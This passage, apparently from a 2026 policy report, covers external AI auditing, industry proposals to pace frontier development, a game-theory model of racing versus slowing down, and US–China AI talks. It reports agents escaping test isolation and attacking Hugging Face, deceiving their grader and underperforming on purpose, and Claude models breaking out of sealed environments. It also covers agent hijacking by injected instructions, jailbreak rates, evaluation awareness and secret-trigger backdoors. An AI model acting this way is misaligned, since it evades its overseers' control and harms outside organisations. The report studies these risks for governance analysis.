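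Staff who fear for their jobs may hold back too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an assessor who depends on interviews learns less if employees believe that talking could get them fired.

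### The same few assessors

Few organizations can do this work. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and METR also employs former Anthropic staff. Some of its donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has long been concerned about AI risk. El Destape reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticized METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. A competitor who shared his view would discount a favourable METR report on Anthropic, even though Anthropic doesn't pay METR.

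The assessors have also helped to write the standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties better than most people, but they have a stake in how much independence a standard requires.

The main defence is that excluding everyone with industry experience would leave almost nobody who understands the systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest rules that would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company but let someone who had recently worked there join as a specialist with a narrow technical task. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and avoid depending on one client for a large share of their income. Other industries typically limit that share to 10 or 15 percent, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors could meet this limit when there are so few frontier companies.

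METR can ask OpenAI and Anthropic the same questions, so neither has to wonder whether the other chose a more lenient examiner. It can also notice a problem at one company and look for it at another. A larger pool of assessors would partly lose these advantages. But if METR's methods have a blind spot, all four assessments share it, and four clean results provide little more assurance than one. One company's secrets could also reach another through an auditor who works for both. Separate teams with different methods would reduce both risks, and Brundage and colleagues require them at AAL-4.

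Shared staff and donors are a much bigger obstacle to trust for a foreign government. Beijing would have little reason to believe an American nonprofit that employs former staff of the companies it assesses, and Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese one. Brundage and colleagues expect that governments would have to be involved in AAL-4 audits and that the audit teams might need members from several countries.

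### What a competitor could act on

The public mainly wants to know how dangerous AI development is overall, and METR's conclusion about the four companies together helps answer that. OpenAI would want to know more specific things about Anthropic, such as how close it is to a breakthrough or whether its agents obey. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and it sent its private reports to the companies they described. OpenAI therefore learned more about how an outsider saw OpenAI than about its rivals.

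The shared findings could still affect a decision to race. In the earlier example of two states, a state that was 85 percent confident in both AIs had to be 58 percent sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself. If evidence that agents everywhere deceive people when tasks are hard lowered its confidence in both AIs to 75 percent, that threshold would fall to 35 percent. If the evidence lowered only its confidence in the rival's AI, the threshold would rise to 64 percent. By avoiding comparisons, METR made its findings less useful for judging one competitor, but possibly more useful for encouraging all of them to slow down.

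Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes some incidents that METR attributed by name to OpenAI and Anthropic. The most useful response for Google's engineers is probably to check whether Google's own agents behave the same way. They would learn less about which company is safest, because the set of known incidents depends partly on what each company chose to report.

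The finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is the easiest for a competitor to act on, and the most likely to make the race worse. A rival that thought it was level with Anthropic might now cut safety work to keep up. This happens in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues when two close competitors learn each other's capabilities. Rivals can still react to Anthropic's speed even though the redactions stop them from copying its methods.

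The same finding may help competitors hold Anthropic to its promises. Anthropic's commitments about its competitors take effect only once its models greatly accelerate AI progress. Thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. If she is right, and if this is the threshold that activates those commitments, a competitor could ask Anthropic whether it now considers itself bound by them.

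However, the pilot does not provide the evidence needed for Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, or for OpenAI to relax its safeguards in response to a careless one. Both require a separate judgement about each company, and Anthropic's promise also requires judgements about companies that did not take part.

An assessor could give such judgements without publishing the evidence. The companies would agree in advance on a few questions, such as whether each had followed its own rules before using a new model internally. The assessor would then publish a yes, a no or a refusal for each company. A competitor would still have to trust the assessor, but it would no longer have to guess which company a finding was about. Others would also notice if a company left the assessment.

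## The 2026 agent break-ins and the proposal to slow down together

In July 2026 OpenAI's competitors learned that its AI agents had attacked another company during a test, behavior that no audit had revealed. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation began to communicate, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also looked for ways to deceive the system that graded them, and some ran experiments that hurt their own chances but helped the group.

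Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident was evidence about whether OpenAI's AI obeyed OpenAI, but it revealed little to competitors about what OpenAI itself wanted. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, describes the incident as the first verifiable case of a leading AI developer losing control of one of its models during a formal test. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model. A competitor that tested only OpenAI's public models, as Anthropic did in 2025, could not have examined that model.

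METR published an investigation of the incident on 26 August. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off, then got into the real systems of outside organizations. By early October, METR was investigating those incidents too.

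A pause would be harder to agree on if competitors blamed the Hugging Face attack on carelessness at OpenAI, and easier if they blamed it on methods that every company uses, as in the earlier two-state example. Anthropic's incidents suggest that the shared methods are at fault. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. His statement is more credible because he could have presented the attack as OpenAI's failure alone.

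### The call to pace the frontier

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites a July statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. After the attack, OpenAI paused work on its next-generation Astra model and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for what it does.

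Amodei (2026) made the most detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as misaligned as the one in July, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

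Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the alignment of powerful agents. Now he thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
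- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step provides evidence and the other two provide restraint. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that all Anthropic promised to do alone was let others watch it. That describes the September pledge fairly, but the step could still be useful because restraint between rivals depends on each knowing what the other is doing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that voluntary standards will work better if permanent evaluators can verify them.

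Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators the kind of access employees have. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support too. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a release would not have prevented the July attack, because most of the agents ran a model that OpenAI had never released.

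President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Each signatory agreed to four layers of control:

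- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. In the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says it should give people more confidence that each laboratory's technology "will work as intended". This report calls that confidence in alignment. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing, so a competitor could not easily compare one company's clean report with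 another's. The companies also did not agree to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead and policing themselves.

### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic was the first company to act on evaluators. In September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that other evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

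The companies then bargained over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Both had promised evaluators independence the month before. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and discussed having staff observe the evaluators or barring them from working inside two companies at once. Such a bar would protect secrets but prevent one team from comparing two competitors from the inside. Anthropic disputed that the report accurately described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

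By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms limit Anthropic more than those for METR's November study of Anthropic's pace, from which the company could redact anything.

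Six researchers can see only part of what a large company does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and processes that have been examined for decades. He expects the six researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

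OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their assignments:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
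- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** is studying the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects could reveal a lot about whether OpenAI's models obey, but none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. The assessors also cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's broader pledge. Thezvi concludes that OpenAI has fallen short of that pledge, but welcomes the work and hopes the pilots lead to broader access.

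Companies also slowed some of their own work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, described Anthropic's measures and proposed principles for a law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

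The delay is a more credible signal than the accord because a company gives up more by making it. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks. But a company can describe a delay it needed anyway as a safety measure. Embedded evaluators could help to detect this, because they can look at when the company was ready to train and why it waited.

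### Why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law limits Amodei's second step. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of some agreements against their harms, but treat others, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever their effects. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as an output restriction, and doubt that the court would then accept safety as a defense. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

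The antitrust risk of a deal depends on its wording and structure. Holland & Knight distinguish between promising to slow development collectively and agreeing to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would be more likely to accept the joint investment, but companies could still race under it. Amodei suggests government mediation or antitrust waivers. A law limiting every company's speed would also avoid the antitrust problem, because competitors would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

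A company that slows down alone has not made an agreement, and it can embed outside evaluators without coordinating with competitors. The law therefore makes it easier for companies to let outsiders watch them than to agree with each other to slow down.

### When two firms would slow down anyway

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, but only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research.

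If a firm's capability is A and its rival's is B, the firm's profit is e^(αA − βB). α measures how much the firm's own progress raises its profit, and β, which is smaller, measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at a rate r.

In the simplest case, the hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Suppose both firms start level with each other and with safety research, each earning a profit of 1. If both race forever, their profits grow at rate α − β, but the chance that they have survived shrinks at rate λ. The total value to each is

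racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

If both instead advance at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow more slowly but there is no disaster:

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which happens when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow from speed 1 to speed g. Slowing together is worthwhile when it reduces the hazard by more than this lost growth.

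With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard must be above 0.5. A hazard of 0.5 means about a 39 percent chance of disaster in one unit of time, which is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real companies.

| Hazard λ | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be stable |
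|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing |

The last column depends on a separate question, which is whether either firm could gain by changing its behavior alone. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, where neither could. They compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy a firm that is behind catches up, a leader may slow down to let it, and firms that are level with each other and with safety advance at speed g. They find two cutoffs:

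- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a level start is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In the example, the cutoff is 0.5 for slowing down together and 1 for slowing down alone. When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but benefits from its rival's slower progress. A firm that slows down alone doesn't get this benefit, so the danger must be greater to justify doing so. If the two firms are level, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger either, because the rival still pushes the frontier forward.

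In the middle range, the firms face a trust dilemma. Both would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a slightly different hazard, in which the leader could pace until its rival caught up and then resume racing. Against a rival that always races, this strategy is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing from the start, so the leader races.

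Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so at a hazard of 0.3, where only racing was possible before, pacing becomes possible too. But firms whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety research may not stop. For the middle row of the table, the formulas imply that two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety research could catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If catching up took longer, they would lose too much growth by waiting and be exposed to disaster for too long.

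### Why hidden capabilities make it harder

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal models stay hidden for a fixed time L until it deploys them. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival may then race too, but it cannot undo the lead.

In the middle range, joint pacing is therefore possible only if models don't stay hidden for too long. With a hazard of 0.9, the limit under Fudenberg and Koh's formula is about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, it is about 0.09, because restraint is then only slightly more valuable than racing and even a short head start is tempting. Once the hazard reaches the upper cutoff, secrecy no longer matters, because restraint is the better choice even against a rival that may be cheating.

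This is an argument for embedded evaluators, and Fudenberg and Koh name METR as an example. An evaluator who reported internal progress would shorten the time during which a company could race unseen. But the evaluators' assignments only partly match this purpose, because OpenAI's four assessors are looking mainly at alignment and safeguards. How fast a company improves its models is also the kind of information it most wants to keep from rivals.

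Disclosure could also backfire. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use for the middle range, a firm races forever once it sees its rival depart from the agreed pace. The firms in their model never misread the evidence, but a real company might mistake a rival's lucky breakthrough for cheating and start the race both hoped to avoid.

The model leaves out beliefs about a rival's alignment. Both firms know the exact hazard, which depends only on how far the leader is ahead of safety, not on which firm leads. A company that thought its own AI was safer than its rival's would have an extra reason to stay ahead, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The model also leaves out domination, since a firm that falls behind loses profit but never its independence. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a government that feared domination would have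 more than profit to lose if its rival cheated.

### A shared danger or a cheap promise

In the model, the break-ins could have changed the companies' behavior by raising their estimates of the hazard. A company that had estimated it at 0.3 would have wanted to race whatever its rival did. If the Hugging Face attack raised that estimate to 0.9, the company would prefer joint restraint but would still need some assurance about its rivals. This fits fairly well with what happened in September, when executives of competing companies said they wanted a slower pace and their first promise was a way to check on each other.

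Critics think the companies have a different motive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would burden new companies far more than rich ones such as Anthropic. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, who says that incumbents with many lawyers would end up writing the rules.

Fudenberg and Koh's model can't settle this dispute because it assumes that development is free. In the model, firms slow down only because they fear disaster. Real companies spend heavily on training, so an agreement to slow down could save them money even if AI were perfectly safe. This is one reason antitrust law treats such agreements with suspicion.

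The mandatory audits in Amodei's plan would have a fixed cost that is harder for a small company to bear. A speed limit at the frontier would mostly restrain whoever is in front, and in the pacing strategy the leader lets its rival catch up. So if Anthropic only wanted to protect its position, it would have more reason to ask for audits than for a limit on its own research. But Anthropic would sacrifice less if the limit also stopped newcomers from overtaking the leaders.

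The companies' largest sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than their pledges. OpenAI interrupted training after the attack, and Anthropic gave up at least six weeks. The accord required little of its signatories, and OpenAI allowed narrower assessments than Altman had promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that risk reports and audits would restrain a company that wanted to game them, and sees no simple way to write a requirement that prevents this.

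Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, after its chief executive signed the accord. This suggests the accord did little to slow Google's releases. The releases don't show how Google responds to a rival's restraint, because Anthropic didn't announce its delay until 30 November.

The incidents therefore make a shared danger plausible, and fear of it can explain some decisions that hurt the companies making them. Self-interest could still play a part, because a company could sincerely fear a disaster and also prefer the safety rules that suit it best. It is more useful for a competitor to know whether the company will keep its word when restraint hurts its business. By early December the companies had given only a few weeks or months of evidence about that.

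Amodei also hopes that competition will spread good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that other companies soon become more interested in those practices. This could work even between companies that distrust each other, as long as the practice helps them hire. But he admits that Anthropic has the most influence this way when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field.

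Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day waiting period delayed American progress by its full length, two of them would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because companies could keep working with their older models while they waited. Still, the United States could more easily sustain a limit on the pace of AI development if China accepted one too.

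## The US–China talks on AI

Before the United States or China agrees to limit AI development, its government has to judge what the other's AI can do and whether the other can control it. American testers can examine many of China's best models closely because their developers publish the weights, but Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights secret. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but not to any limit on development.

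### How the United States tests Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates AI models for the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best.

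CAISI also tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent with malicious instructions while it worked for somebody else. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. This is some evidence of weak alignment, because an agent that strangers can redirect does not reliably do what its operator wants. R1-0528 also answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models, but that mostly shows a risk of misuse. CAISI also complained that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models, but this may be evidence of alignment if DeepSeek meant them to.

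In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives these scores, among others:

| Task | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
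| Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI combined the results by treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). On CAISI's published scale, V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1260, and each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance.

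CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was about as capable as American models only two months old. The difference would matter to an American government considering a slowdown, because a six-week delay, like the one Anthropic later announced, would use up less than a fifth of an eight-month lead but most of a two-month lead.

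### An evaluator with a stake in the result

CAISI isn't a neutral judge of Chinese AI. When it published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates. His department, which includes CAISI, also tries to preserve China's lag by restricting chip exports. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It describes the gap in CAISI's chart as widening, whereas an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap.

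CAISI took some steps to guard against bias. It chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. Anyone with enough computing power can also download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests. But China's government can't repeat the software-rewriting test, on which V4 Pro did much worse than the American models, because CAISI keeps it private. CAISI has a good reason for the secrecy, since a developer may have trained its model on public questions, but it makes the results harder for China to check.

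A second evaluator can make the results more credible. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute together assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, Kimi K3 and leading American models tried to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's engine. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American models averaged 76.2 percent and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

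Kimi K3 was still dangerous. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it completed 17 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. British testers had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The British testers are a useful check on CAISI, although China may not regard an American ally as neutral.

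### What published weights leave unsettled

Someone with a model's weights can run it on their own computers as often as they like, without the developer's permission. They can also study its internal activity, which OpenAI and Anthropic could not do with each other's models in 2025. CAISI's published results mainly measure what models can do, so they make little use of this access to internal activity.

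Even thorough testing would not settle whether a Chinese model is aligned. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and behavioral tests are less reliable when a model can recognize that it is being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that this evaluation awareness rose in Chinese models from almost none to nearly American levels in a few months. V4 Pro's reasoning during one test described the scenario as probably fictional.

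Weights also do not include a record of how the developer trained the model. A developer could, for example, train a model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase could run thousands of tests without finding the fault.

Tests of a public model also can't show what a Chinese company or ministry is doing in private. It could use a stronger model internally, or give the same model different instructions and tools. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that Americans in the field wonder whether China's stated focus on practical applications is a cover for a hidden project to build AGI.

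Moonshot also gives up some control by publishing the weights. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and train it to behave differently, so we can't infer much about modified copies from evidence that the original obeys Moonshot. If someone later finds a dangerous flaw, Moonshot can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

### What China can see of American models

On 30 September 2026, Liu Chong, a researcher who heads a technology and strategy centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), complained that many of the most advanced American AI models are closed and that outsiders are increasingly worried about them. He wanted American companies to take the lead in disclosing information about risks. CICIR has ties to China's Ministry of State Security. 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* relays Liu's remarks from a Hong Kong newspaper's account.

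Liu wanted the two countries to define their terms together, including how much autonomy is dangerous, which behavior counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. He did not ask either side to share core technology or model parameters. He also favored a system that adjusts as the risks change, rather than abstract "red lines". Unofficial talks have already done some of the work on definitions. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, have held 14 dialogues on AI and security since 2019 and have each published three studies of AI terms.

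The complaint has merit, because China has to judge American models partly from reports by their developers or by American assessors. But more disclosure would also help Chinese companies compete, since details of how an agent escaped its controls can reveal its capabilities. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese companies of learning too much from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company that receives many prompts from China can't easily tell whether the sender wants to check its model or copy it.

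### Why the first talks disappointed the Americans

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to restrict a capability as a "trap".

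A Chinese account is more favorable. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, calls the meeting a cautious but meaningful step because it made AI a standing topic between the governments. The two accounts are compatible because Sun values the fact that the talks took place, whereas the American participants had hoped to discuss how to prevent a disaster.

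The Chinese suspicion is easy to understand, because if both countries stopped where they were, the United States would keep its lead. China would have a reason to accept a halt only if it feared an AI disaster more than staying behind, or expected to fall further behind anyway. In 2024, its delegation apparently did not fear such a disaster very much.

One reason may be confidence in the Chinese state. Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, relaying New York Times reporting, describes a belief that the authorities could stop an escaped AI by cutting off the internet or a city's electricity. A government that believes this may race even if it has little confidence that its AI will obey. In the earlier two-state example, this belief would lower the expected harm from a catastrophe, so a mutual pause would look less valuable.

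Chinese views on AI vary widely. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and reports that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. In September 2026, China's minister of state security published an essay naming six main risks from AI, including one to the country's political regime. But China rejected American calls for a slowdown, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

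Americans disagree about whether China's lack of interest in AGI is sincere. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders are less focused on it, and most insiders the Los Angeles Times describes think the state's guidance to companies reflects its true priorities. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts this. He says China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another strategy. If Sullivan is right, American negotiators have to persuade China that AGI poses a danger, but if Remler is right, Chinese officials may already understand the danger and play it down to get better terms.

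*超越二元论* (祁, 2025) argues that when countries perceive different levels of risk, their willingness to cooperate and their precautions also become unequal. This fits the Geneva talks fairly well, since the more worried side was also the one asking for limits.

### The understanding on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached one understanding, in Lima in November 2024. 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from Chinese state television, gives the wording as maintaining human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the Chinese wording, an AI could still sort radar signals or recommend a response as long as a person made the final decision.

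Neither country can check whether the other keeps its promise to require a human decision before launching nuclear weapons, but the promise needs little trust. A country that keeps it protects itself against its own AI's mistakes, even if its rival doesn't. Requiring a human decision makes a launch somewhat slower, but both governments probably wanted a person to decide anyway. A limit on training frontier AI would be much harder to keep without verification, because a country that complied alone could fall permanently behind.

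### How Claude Mythos revived the talks

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but says it showed little interest. The administration changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to break into computer systems. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Anthropic gave access only to its own researchers, a few trusted partners and vetted security researchers, and compares this with how governments handle sensitive military technology.

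The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm in both capitals led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Both governments had reason to worry about what Mythos could do if it escaped control or if criminals obtained a similar model. China also had to consider that the United States might use Mythos successfully, and proof that the model obeyed Anthropic would have done little to ease that concern.

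Trump and Xi met in Beijing between 13 and 15 May. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (aisafetychina) reports that China's foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the upcoming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the meeting's three most important achievements. His phrase suggested that the talks would produce rules, which went further than the dialogue promised in the Chinese statement.

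### What the governments agreed in September

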